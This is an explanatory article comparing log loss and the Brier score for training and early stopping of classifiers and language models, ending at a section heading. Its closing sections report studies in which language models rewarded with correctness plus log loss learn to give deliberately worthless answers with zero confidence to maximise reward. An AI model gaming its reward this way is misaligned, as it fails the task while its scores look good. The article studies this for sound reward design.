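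The exact average takes a lot of computation, so Marsden and colleagues tested an approximation. They fitted models to random subsets containing two-thirds of the data and averaged the predictions, giving more weight to models with a lower log loss. In one test, they trained logistic regressions to tell handwritten 3s from 8s on up to 200 images, some of which showed typed digits instead. As the share of typed digits rose from 0 to 20%, the best single model did worse, while the average did about as well as before. The experiment measured log loss, so it supports averaging when the model is wrong but doesn't show how much the Brier score would improve.

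## Experiments that train classifiers on one loss and test them on another

The direct way to test log loss as a stand-in for the Brier score is to train the same model once on each loss, tune both versions with equal care and compare their Brier scores on new cases. Several teams have trained the same neural network both ways, but most compared the results by accuracy or calibration, which are only rough guides to the Brier score. Other experiments train only on log loss and vary the score used to decide when to stop training or which settings to use.

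### A random start and a trained start

In *Cross-Entropy vs. Squared Error Training*, Golik, Doetsch and Ney (2013) trained networks to recognise speech and handwriting. The speech network learned from 50 hours of English to sort short slices of sound into 4,500 classes. The handwriting network learned from 747 lines of text to sort slices of an image into 79 characters. Both ended in a softmax layer, which extends the logistic function to many classes by turning raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one. Squared error on those probabilities, summed over the classes, is the many-class version of the Brier score.

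The table gives the share of words that the complete recognition systems got wrong on evaluation data.

| Training | Speech | Handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss from a random start | 30.9% | 22.7% |
| Squared error from a random start | 47.4% | 24.4% |
| Log loss first, then squared error | 30.5% | 21.9% |

When training started from random weights, squared error did much worse than log loss on speech, even after a search over learning rates, starting weights and stopping rules. Golik and colleagues attributed this to the weak gradients that squared error gives for confident mistakes. They plotted the gradients and found that many misclassified training examples produced almost no gradient.

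Switching to squared error after training on log loss improved both systems slightly. The speech network needed only three more epochs (passes through the training data). Extra training on log loss had not helped as much, so the improvement probably came from the change of loss. On the speech development data, the switch also lowered squared error by 1.2%. This is close to the comparison a developer targeting the Brier score would want, although the team also used the development data for tuning and reported no repeated runs.

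The results fit the theory fairly well. Log loss helps a network recover from a bad start. Once most of the confident mistakes are gone, training on the Brier score can resolve the remaining trade-offs in ways that improve that score.

### Squared error on raw outputs

Seven years later, *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020) challenged the belief that squared error is a poor loss for classification. Hui and Belkin compared it with cross-entropy on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision, using larger and more modern networks and averaging over five random starts. Squared error gave equal or better accuracy on 22 of them.

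Many of the differences in accuracy were a few tenths of a percentage point, and the larger ones did not consistently favor either loss. On a small data set of paraphrased sentences, the language model BERT reached 83.8% accuracy with squared error and 82.1% with log loss. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, the network EfficientNet reached 74.6% with squared error and 77.0% with log loss.

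Hui and Belkin removed the softmax layer when they trained on squared error, because it seemed to hinder optimisation. Without that layer, a network's output for a class can be −0.2 or 1.3, which is not a probability, so its squared error is not a Brier score. For tasks with 1,000 classes, they also raised the target for the correct class from 1 to 30, which takes the outputs even further from probabilities.

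For a yes-or-no task trained with targets of 0 and 1, a developer could clip the outputs to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping never raises the squared error, because the outcome is always within that range. Hui and Belkin did not pursue this because they left calibration out of their study.

Accuracy can't substitute for the Brier score because it depends only on which class has the highest output. A model that gives every correct answer a probability of 51% is as accurate as one that gives every correct answer 99%, but its Brier score is far worse. The study is therefore good evidence that squared error can train modern networks to classify well, but weak evidence about which loss gives better probabilities.

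### Small collections of images

A more recent study, *Generative Cross-Entropy* (Zhan, Zhou and Shen, 2026), keeps the probabilities. It proposes a new loss for training with few labels and compares it with several existing ones, including log loss and the Brier score. The experiments trained two image networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, on 2,000 or 5,000 images from each of three standard collections. They used the same network, optimiser and data augmentation (random changes to the training images) for every loss compared, and averaged each result over five random starts.

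Training on the Brier score gave higher accuracy than training on log loss in seven of the 12 comparisons and lower accuracy in the other five. Most gaps were below one percentage point.

Zhan and colleagues measured the expected calibration error of ResNet-50 in six settings. They grouped predictions by the probability of the most likely class and averaged the gaps between that probability and the actual accuracy. Training on the Brier score gave the lower error in all six settings, but only by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points, and the errors were large. With 2,000 images from Mini-ImageNet, the hardest of the three collections, the error was 32.9 points after training on log loss and 32.6 after training on the Brier score.

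Replacing log loss with the Brier score therefore did little to reduce overconfidence. A network flexible enough to fit every training label can lower both losses by giving each label a probability close to 100%. It then tends to be just as confident on new images, where it is wrong much more often.

Focal loss gave better calibration than either of them in all six settings. It multiplies the log loss on each case by a power of one minus the probability given to the correct class, so cases the model already gets right count for less. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) had already promoted it as a way to train well-calibrated networks, and included training on the Brier score among its baselines.

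Focal loss's success in improving calibration is a little odd, because it is not a proper score. With an exponent of 2 and a true probability of 90%, its expected value is lowest at a prediction of about 69%. With unlimited data, it would make a flexible model underconfident. With limited data, that bias can offset the overconfidence that comes from fitting the training labels too closely. A loss can therefore improve calibration in an experiment without being a better measure of how accurate the predicted probabilities are.

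Zhan and colleagues did not report Brier scores for the test images alongside these results. Accuracy and calibration error don't determine the Brier score, which also depends on how well the predictions separate easy cases from hard ones.

### Basketball forecasts scored both ways

*Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning* (Habib, 2025) comes closest to the direct test. Habib trained two kinds of network, an LSTM and a transformer, on each loss to predict the winners of US college tournament games from ratings, tournament seedings and past results. Habib then scored them on the 2024 season. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so higher is better.

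| Network | Training loss | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Log loss | 0.1617 | 0.8317 |
| LSTM | Brier score | 0.1589 | 0.8274 |
| Transformer | Log loss | 0.1638 | 0.8473 |
| Transformer | Brier score | 0.1609 | 0.8426 |

Training on the Brier score instead of log loss lowered the Brier score by just under 2% for both networks. But the networks trained on log loss ranked the games slightly better, so their disadvantage on the Brier score seems to come from calibration. Habib's calibration figures support this. If calibration is the cause, recalibrating those networks might have closed or even reversed the gap.

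The evidence is thin because Habib used the 2024 season to choose settings and decide when to stop training as well as to score the models, and reported no repeated runs. The stopping rule also depended on the training loss. Habib kept the version of each log-loss network with the lowest validation log loss, and the version of each Brier network with the lowest validation Brier score. The second rule favours a low Brier score whatever the network was trained on. The transformer's scores in the paper's text (0.1667 and 0.1602) also differ from those in its main table, though they too favour training on the Brier score.

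### Settings that suit log loss

An experiment meant to compare losses can easily end up measuring differences that come from training settings, such as the learning rate. With a yes-or-no outcome and a logistic link, the Brier score has a weaker gradient than log loss, so plain gradient descent takes steps at most half as large at the same learning rate.

The imbalance also affects regularisation. To keep a model from fitting the training data too closely, many developers add a penalty on large coefficients to the loss. If they leave the penalty unchanged when they switch to the Brier score, its effect relative to that of the data at least doubles. Habib's networks had such a penalty. If it was the same for both losses, stronger regularisation could explain part of the better calibration after training on the Brier score.

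Golik and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each loss. For handwriting, the best rate was ten times as high for squared error as for log loss, so using one rate for both would have made squared error look worse than it was. Hui and Belkin raised the learning rate for squared error but otherwise mostly kept settings that earlier researchers had chosen for log loss. Their comparison therefore probably understates how well squared error can perform.

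Zhan and colleagues used the same learning rates and penalty for every loss, so their results show what happens when someone swaps the loss and changes nothing else, as many people will. The small differences in accuracy could easily come from these settings, so the results don't establish how the losses compare when each has the settings that suit it.

### Why log loss stops training early

Even developers who always train on log loss have to choose a score for deciding which version of the model to keep. They usually check the model on validation data after every epoch and keep the version that scores best, which is called early stopping. The validation score is often log loss too.

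In 2017, Guo and colleagues pointed out that a deep network's log loss on new cases can start to rise while the share of cases it misclassifies is still falling. Suppose that at epoch 20 a model gives its predicted outcome a probability of 90% in every case and is right 90% of the time. By epoch 60 it is right 91% of the time, but it gives its predicted outcome a probability of 99%.

| | Epoch 20 | Epoch 60 |
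|---|---|---|
| Share of cases misclassified | 10% | 9% |
| Log loss | 0.325 | 0.424 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| Log loss after recalibration | 0.325 | 0.303 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.090 | 0.082 |

The 9% of cases that the later model gets wrong account for about 98% of its log loss. Each mistake adds 4.6, compared with 2.3 at epoch 20. The Brier score for a mistake rises only from 0.81 to 0.98, and the drop in the number of mistakes more than offsets this increase.

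A developer who uses log loss to decide when to stop training would keep the model from epoch 20, while one who uses the Brier score would keep the model from epoch 60. The later model already has the better Brier score and is much better after recalibration. Recalibration is simple because the later model is overconfident in the same way every time. Halving its log-odds turns 99% into about 91%, which matches its accuracy.

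The two scores don't always disagree. If the later model had been right only 90% of the time, its Brier score would have been 0.098, and both scores would have favoured epoch 20.

### Choosing a model by how well it could do after recalibration

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a method in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. They split a model's loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after the best possible recalibration. For the Brier score, refinement error is the uncertainty in the outcomes minus the discrimination, in the terms used earlier.

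A classifier's error in confidence and its error in telling cases apart often reach their lowest points at different times. Berta and colleagues describe how this typically happens in a deep network. Once the network separates the training cases well, it has to become very confident to keep lowering its training loss. It is then overconfident on new cases, although it may still be learning to tell them apart. Stopping at the lowest total loss is a compromise that minimizes neither error.

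Since recalibration can remove much of the calibration error later, Berta and colleagues propose choosing the epoch by refinement error alone. Computing this error exactly would require finding the best possible recalibration function, and such a broad search would overfit the validation data. They therefore use temperature scaling, which multiplies a model's log-odds by one positive number (for more than two classes, it multiplies the log probabilities by that number, then rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to one). After each epoch, they find the number that minimizes validation log loss. They keep the model from the epoch with the lowest loss after scaling, and apply the scaling to that model.

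The experiments used two image networks, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, and three image datasets. Each network trained on log loss for 300 epochs, ten times per dataset, with a tenth of the training images held back for validation. The table gives the Brier score on test images, averaged over the ten runs, with temperature scaling applied to every final model. The scores are sums over all classes, so they range from 0 to 2.

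| Images and network | Stopped on log loss | Stopped on Brier score | Stopped on log loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.061 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.366 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.300 | 0.298 | 0.298 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.042 |

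On CIFAR-10, stopping training based on the Brier score instead of log loss lowered the test Brier score by 8% to 9%, well beyond the variation between runs. It made almost no difference on the other two datasets.

The stopping rules choose between epochs of the same training runs, so the learning rate, the penalty and the training loss can't explain the differences between their results. The experiment doesn't test training on the Brier score, but it shows that a developer with a Brier target can end up with a worse Brier score by using log loss to decide when to stop.

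On CIFAR-100, stopping on log loss after scaling improved log loss instead. For ResNet-18, it lowered test log loss from 1.015 to 0.983, while the Brier score hardly changed. A developer who reported only one score would reach a different conclusion about whether the method worked depending on which score they chose.

### Tables of data and the choice of settings

Berta and colleagues also ran a larger test on tabular data, where each case is a row of numbers and categories. On 196 data sets, they trained XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, and two kinds of neural network. For each of five random splits of a data set, they tried 30 random combinations of settings and used the validation score to choose both the settings and the stopping point.

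Training stopped earliest on average when log loss was the stopping criterion, and later when the Brier score was. It also stopped later when scores were computed after temperature scaling rather than before. In the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 cases, choosing when to stop by the Brier score or by refinement error worked well when the Brier score was the target. When log loss was the target, using the Brier score to choose when to stop worked about as well as using log loss itself.

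Choosing by accuracy often led to a poor log loss, even after scaling, which is a reason not to conclude from the epoch-60 example that accuracy is the better guide. Accuracy ignores how far a prediction is from 50%, so it can miss large changes in how well a model separates its cases.

The results were noisy for smaller data sets. The advantage of choosing by refinement error became clear at about 10,000 cases, of which 1,600 were for validation. With fewer, chance differences between epochs or settings can outweigh the real ones. The study reports scores for whole groups of data sets, so it is a good guide to what usually happens but not to what will happen on any one data set.

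Berta and colleagues also analyzed the choice of settings mathematically, using logistic regression on two groups of cases with bell-shaped distributions. The direction of the coefficient vector determines how the model ranks cases, and therefore the refinement error, while the vector's length determines how confident the predictions are. A penalty on large coefficients changes both, and Berta and colleagues show that the penalty with the lowest refinement error generally differs from the one with the lowest calibration error. Temperature scaling changes only the length, so a developer can choose the penalty that gives the best ranking and correct the confidence afterwards.

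### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration can remove some of the disagreement between the two losses. The earlier model that assumed a risk ratio of ten when the true ratio was 50 overestimated the low risk and underestimated the high one, whichever loss it was trained on. Both versions rank the groups correctly, so with enough data, a recalibration that can adjust each prediction separately would make either version's predictions match the true risks.

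Temperature scaling couldn't do this because it moves all predictions below 50% in the same direction, and here the lower prediction has to fall while the higher one has to rise. Adding a second parameter that shifts all the log-odds up or down would let it fit both groups.

Recalibrating a model by applying a function to its predictions would not fix the one in Hand and Vinciotti's example, where the fitted boundaries run at the wrong angle. That model gives the same prediction to cases with different true probabilities, so any function of that prediction also gives them the same value. If the two losses lead to models that rank cases differently, the choice between them still matters after recalibration.

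According to Berta and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found in 2021 that changing the training loss can improve calibration before recalibration, but not after it. The small advantage of training on the Brier score in the image experiments, and perhaps the one in basketball, may therefore disappear if the developer recalibrates.

The method of recalibration matters too. Silva Filho and colleagues warn against fitting a logistic curve directly to the probabilities of an overconfident classifier. The curve pushes predictions away from the middle when they need to move towards it, so it can make matters worse, and it will even spoil predictions that were calibrated to begin with. They describe a more flexible alternative, beta calibration, which turns a prediction s into one with log-odds of

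a ln s − b ln(1 − s) + c.

When a = b = 1 and c = 0, the prediction doesn't change. When a = b and c = 0, the method is the same as temperature scaling for a yes-or-no outcome. When a and b differ, the method can correct high and low predictions by different amounts.

Isotonic regression is optimal under both losses on the cases used to fit it, but in Berta and colleagues' tests on tabular data it did considerably worse on new cases than temperature scaling, a less flexible method that fits only one number. In the same tests, temperature scaling improved the Brier score less than log loss, and only the better implementations improved the Brier score at all. This would be expected if much of the gain comes from softening a few extreme predictions, which count for far more under log loss than under the Brier score.

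Recalibration also needs cases that the model has not trained on. Zhan and colleagues left it out because they had too few images to spare. The choice of training loss may therefore matter more with a few hundred labelled cases than with 10,000.

### When the Brier score is hard to compute

In some medical problems, developers train on likelihood partly because they can't compute the Brier score directly. For example, a survival model predicts how long a patient will live, and its developers may judge it by the Brier score for an event such as surviving five years. But some patients' outcomes are censored, meaning researchers stop observing them before they die and know only that they lived at least that long.

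The likelihood can easily include patients who leave a study early if the time they leave gives no further information about when they will die. A patient last seen alive after three years contributes the predicted probability of surviving three years. The five-year Brier score depends on whether that patient was alive at five years, which is unknown.

The usual solution is to leave out patients lost before the outcome is known and give the others more weight. Suppose half the patients would still be under observation after five years if none of them died. A patient still under observation then counts double, to represent one who left as well. If the corresponding share after two years is 80%, a patient who dies at two years counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times.

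To calculate these weights, developers need a model of when patients leave the study. Scoring that model with the Brier score also requires weights, because a patient who dies can no longer leave. Those weights have to come from the survival model, so developers need each model to score the other.

In *Inverse-Weighted Survival Games*, Han and colleagues (2021) proposed training the two models together. Each model minimises a Brier score weighted by the other's predictions, which stay fixed during that step. Han and colleagues proved that if both models reach the true distributions, training will not move them away. They proved that this is the only such resting point for one special case only, so in general the models might settle elsewhere. The method optimised the Brier score in simulations, and they also applied it to data on cancer patients and the critically ill.

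Training on the Brier score has a drawback here that it doesn't have in ordinary classification. If only 5% of patients would still be under observation at the chosen time, each patient who is still observed counts 20 times, so a few unusual patients can dominate the loss. Training on likelihood avoids these weights, so it may still give the better Brier score when many patients leave early and the survival model is roughly right.

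## Experiments with language models rewarded by different scoring rules

The classifiers described so far turn a raw output into a probability, so training can follow the slope of the loss. A large language model can instead write its forecast as text, such as "0.7", after several paragraphs of reasoning. Developers can train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The score, or reward, can be minus the log loss or minus the Brier score.

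The choice of scoring rule seems to matter little when the model forecasts events it can't influence, but it matters far more when the model has to both choose an answer and state the probability that the answer is correct.

### How a score becomes a reward

For each question, the model samples a group of answers. Training compares each answer's reward with the group's average, then makes the model more likely to produce the above-average answers and less likely to produce the below-average ones. The table shows four sampled forecasts of an event that happened.

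| Stated probability | Brier reward | Difference from average | Log reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.34 | −1.61 | −0.79 |
| 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.06 | −0.92 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | +0.14 | −0.51 | +0.30 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.22 | +0.59 |

Both rewards push the model towards the higher forecasts. If the event had not happened, both would have pushed it towards the lower ones.

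A single outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a die that lands on six. A forecast of one in six receives a lower reward than a forecast of certainty, although one in six was right. The correct probability earns the highest reward only on average. To test how much this noise impairs learning, Levy took arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and randomly replaced each answer with 100 or 0, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100. In one run, a small model learned almost as well as it did from the exact answers, but in another it did little better than a model rewarded only for the format of its answers.

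*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the group's average reward leaves the expected direction of training unchanged and only shrinks the step, by one eighth for a group of eight. But the standard form of the method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which the paper shows can shift the probability that training aims for.

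For example, suppose all the forecasts in a group lie close to some value q. As a forecast increases, its reward rises at a rate of (1 − q)w(q) if the event happens and falls at a rate of q × w(q) if it doesn't, where w is the score's weight function. Dividing by the spread of the rewards cancels both rates, so a slightly higher forecast gains as much when the event happens as it loses when it doesn't. If the event has a 70% chance, the higher forecast gains more often than it loses, however high the forecasts already are. Training therefore pushes them towards 100%, as absolute error would. Because the weight function also cancels, log loss and the Brier score would give nearly the same signal.

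Ye and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct. Most of the experiments below leave this step out.

A developer also has to decide how to score answers that contain no readable probability. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), which uses minus the Brier score as its reward, describes two options, a reward of −1 or −0.25. A forecast of 50% always earns −0.25, and a forecast equal to the true probability earns at least that much on average, so even the milder penalty creates no incentive to leave the number out.

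### Five rewards for one forecaster

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to forecast yes-or-no events in the news. For example, it had to forecast whether the US government would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on imports from India before March 2026. They gave it only news from before a cutoff date, which was 15 January for this question.

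The researchers used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, and 28.5% of the test questions turned out positive. They trained five versions of the model for 200 steps each, sampling eight forecasts per question. Every setting except the reward was the same across versions, including the starting model, questions and learning rate.

All five rewards were strictly proper. Besides log loss and the Brier score, they included the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²), and two scores from Buja and colleagues' beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, with a peak at 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) puts most weight around 50%.

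At test time, each version made five forecasts per question, and the table shows averages over all five. Lower is better in every column except AUC.

| Reward | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
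| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |

The models trained on the Brier score and on log loss each did best on the score they were trained on. But their Brier scores differed by only 0.0005, about a fortieth of either model's improvement over the untrained model. Forecasting 28.5% for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.204.

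None of the models trained on the other three rewards ranked first on its own score. The spherical and Beta(2,8) models each came third of five, and the Beta(8,8) model came last. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, each would have at least tied for first, so the training evidently fell well short of that ideal.

The weight function may explain the result for Beta(8,8). Its weight at a probability of 10% is less than a thousandth of its weight at 50%, so the reward barely distinguishes a forecast of 5% from one of 15%. Most of the events in this data set didn't happen, so many of the best forecasts were probably low, and in that range the reward gives the model little to learn from.

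### Three repeats

A gap of 0.0005 could easily come from chance in training, such as which answers the model sampled. Turtel and colleagues therefore trained the log and Brier versions three more times each, with different random seeds.

| | Log reward, mean (range) | Brier reward, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1651 (0.1638–0.1670) | 0.1662 (0.1635–0.1682) |
| Log loss | 0.5126 (0.5096–0.5184) | 0.5242 (0.5195–0.5268) |
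| Calibration error | 0.0426 (0.0312–0.0632) | 0.0655 (0.0589–0.0732) |
| AUC | 0.7395 (0.7354–0.7431) | 0.7395 (0.7331–0.7521) |

The order on the Brier score reversed, with the models trained on log loss slightly better on average. However, the difference of 0.0011 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.0017, and the best single run was trained on the Brier score. These results therefore give no good reason to expect either reward to produce the better Brier score.

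The difference in log loss looks more reliable, because every run trained on log loss beat every run trained on the Brier score. Calibration error was also lower on average after training on log loss, although the two ranges overlap. The Brier-trained model had better ranking in the main run, but the average AUC was the same for both.

In this experiment, models trained on log loss did as well on the Brier score as models trained on the Brier score itself. But the models trained on the Brier score did slightly worse on log loss than those trained on it directly.

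### Bias, information and noise

Models with nearly the same Brier score can make different kinds of mistakes. Turtel and colleagues split the Brier score into bias, information and noise, using a statistical model that Satopää and colleagues published in 2021. Bias means that forecasts are too high or too low on average. Information is the variation in forecasts that tracks outcomes, and noise is the rest, as when a model gives 40% and then 60% for the same question and the same news.

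The table shows how much each part contributed to the improvement over the untrained model in the main run, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score.

| Reward | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Brier | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |

The totals are almost equal, at about 10%, but the Brier-trained model gained more from information and the log-trained model more from reduced noise. The same difference appeared across the three extra runs, where the Brier reward's advantage in information was about 2.5% of the Brier score and the log reward's advantage in noise was about 2.3%. The log-trained models also had less bias, which gave them another 1.2%. Under the statistical model, the probability of each of these differences is above 99.9%, but that figure depends on the model's assumptions, and three runs per reward is a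 small number.

More information should improve the ranking of cases and more noise should worsen it, so the two effects may have cancelled in the AUC. Whether forecasts differ in information or noise matters to a developer who can run several forecasts per question, because combining them removes some of the noise. Taking the median of five forecasts in the main run lowered the Brier score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 for the Brier-trained model and from 0.1653 to 0.1627 for the log-trained one. The Brier-trained model was then ahead on log loss too, by 0.5029 to 0.5050. It gained more from combining, as would be expected if its forecasts were noisier.

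The reward may not have caused these profiles directly. In the main run, the Brier-trained model wrote about 1,090 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, and the log-trained model wrote about 450. The two versions with the longest answers, Brier and Beta(8,8), also gained the most information. Longer reasoning could explain that gain, but the experiment can't show whether the reward or chance made the answers longer.

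The shared learning rate is another reason for caution, because the log rewards in the four-forecast example vary roughly twice as much as the Brier rewards. Turtel and colleagues also clipped all forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, which removed part of the difference between log loss and the Brier score. They tested only one model on one set of news questions, and a data set with many one-in-a-thousand events might well give a different result.

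### When the model chooses what it is scored on

A model that answers a question and then states its confidence chooses the answer, and therefore how likely that answer is to be right, whereas a model that forecasts whether the government will lift tariffs can't change the outcome.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions and state their confidence. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes guessing worthwhile and does not reward the model for stating its uncertainty. A model they trained with this reward gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%, although it was right only 63% of the time. They therefore subtracted the Brier score of the stated confidence from the correctness reward.

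Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right and the model honestly states p as its confidence. The expected correctness reward is p, and the expected Brier score of an honest forecast is p(1 − p), so the expected total is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises steadily with p. The model earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

With log loss in place of the Brier score, the expected total is

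p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The derivative of the total reward is 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative until p reaches 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. Up to that point, the total reward falls as the model's answers get better. It then rises but stays below zero until p is about 0.65.

| Chance of being right, p | Expected reward with Brier score | Expected reward with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
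| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With log loss, a model earns 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong if it states zero confidence, which is more than the −0.19 it earns on average for an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success. The model can therefore gain by giving a nonsense answer to any question it has less than a 65% chance of getting right.

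Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. Suppose the model raises its chance of being right by a small amount d. The correctness reward rises by d on average, while the expected loss changes by d times the difference between the loss for a right answer and the loss for a wrong one. (The stated confidence changes too, but near the honest value this has almost no effect.) Better answers always pay if this difference is never more than 1, the reward for being right. For the Brier score, the difference is

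(1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p,

which never exceeds 1. For log loss it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. A correctness reward of 5 would shrink the range in which better answers lower the reward to probabilities below 0.7%, but no finite reward would remove it.

Log loss is still a proper score here, since the best confidence to state for any given answer is the true probability that it is correct. The trouble comes from adding log loss to a reward for correctness when the model controls which answer is scored. The Brier score can cause the same trouble. On its own, it gives a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence the best possible score, the same as a certainly right answer with full confidence. If the Brier penalty has twice the weight of the correctness reward, an answer with probability p of being correct, stated with confidence p, has an expected total of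 p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is between 0 and 50%, so a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence, which totals zero, scores better. At equal weight, the Brier score works because the correctness reward is just large enough to outweigh the penalty.

### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues first tested the prediction on a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt also allowed it to answer "−1" with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the Brier term was right 34.4% of the time and well calibrated. The model trained with the log term almost always answered "−1", and its accuracy fell to 0%.

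The failed model got every answer wrong but stated zero confidence each time, so its Brier score was a perfect 0.00. The working model scored 0.22. A developer who looked only at the Brier score would have chosen the failed model.

They then trained a larger set of models on HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions whose answers require information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions.

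| Reward | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Correctness and log loss | 59.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The log version did slightly worse than the Brier version on all three measures, but it didn't collapse. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model happens to give. The guessing game's instructions offered a worthless answer, while on HotpotQA the model would have had to find that strategy by chance. The test questions in the table also had both paragraphs, so these results might not show it if the model had learned to give up only on questions with missing paragraphs.

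Damani and colleagues took a model already trained to answer correctly and continued training it for calibration alone, using the Brier score with no reward for correctness. Its accuracy fell to zero. When they applied this training only to the text that discussed and stated the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

Their baselines include another method that leaves the answers unchanged, and it compares the two losses directly. They trained a separate classifier to predict whether the first model's answers were right, once on log loss and once on squared error. Neither loss had a consistent advantage. On questions like those in training, both versions had the same Brier score, 0.22 on HotpotQA and 0.15 on mathematics. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the log version did better after training on HotpotQA (0.27 against 0.32), and the squared-error version did better after training on mathematics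 (0.28 against 0.34).

### A reply with clearer failures

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues found the failure that Damani and colleagues had predicted but seen only in the guessing game. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters instead of 7 billion on HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed. The table gives the model's accuracy by difficulty.

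| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and 0.19 × log loss | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Log loss only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

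The pattern fits the theory well. Accuracy fell most with the full log term, where giving up earns a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance of being right is below 65%. It fell less with the double Brier term, where the threshold is 50%. In both cases, accuracy fell most in relative terms on the hard questions. In some answers the model wrote "Unknown" and stated a confidence of 0.

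The drop in accuracy varied between data sets. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the full log term and the double Brier term each brought accuracy to almost zero. On the original HotpotQA, with no paragraphs removed, accuracy barely changed, from 65.7% with correctness alone to 64.7% with the log term. The average chance of being right was already near the threshold, so giving up offered less extra reward.

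Reducing the weight on log loss prevented the failure in practice. The weight of 0.19 is 1/ln 202, which ensures that better answers receive a higher expected reward at every probability above 1/203. Tan and colleagues also suggest clipping the stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203, which would remove the remaining gap.

If the confidence part of the reward is a proper scoring rule, the designer can check that the reward is safe by comparing only the rewards at a confidence close to 0. A right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at that confidence. When correctness and the Brier score have equal weight, both answers earn 0, so the reward passes. With log loss, the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the confidence approaches 0, so the reward fails at any weight unless the designer clips the confidence.

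Tan and colleagues built a reward that keeps the unlimited penalty for confident wrong answers but still favors answers that are more likely to be right. It pays c for a right answer with confidence c and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so when confidence is honest, the expected reward always rises with the chance of being right. In training, this reward roughly matched the accuracy of the correctness-only reward on three of the four data sets. On the difficult mathematics problems, however, it trained badly even though its incentives were right. Accuracy on the easiest questions was only 33%, compared with 53% for the correctness-only reward.

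### A log reward built to be safe

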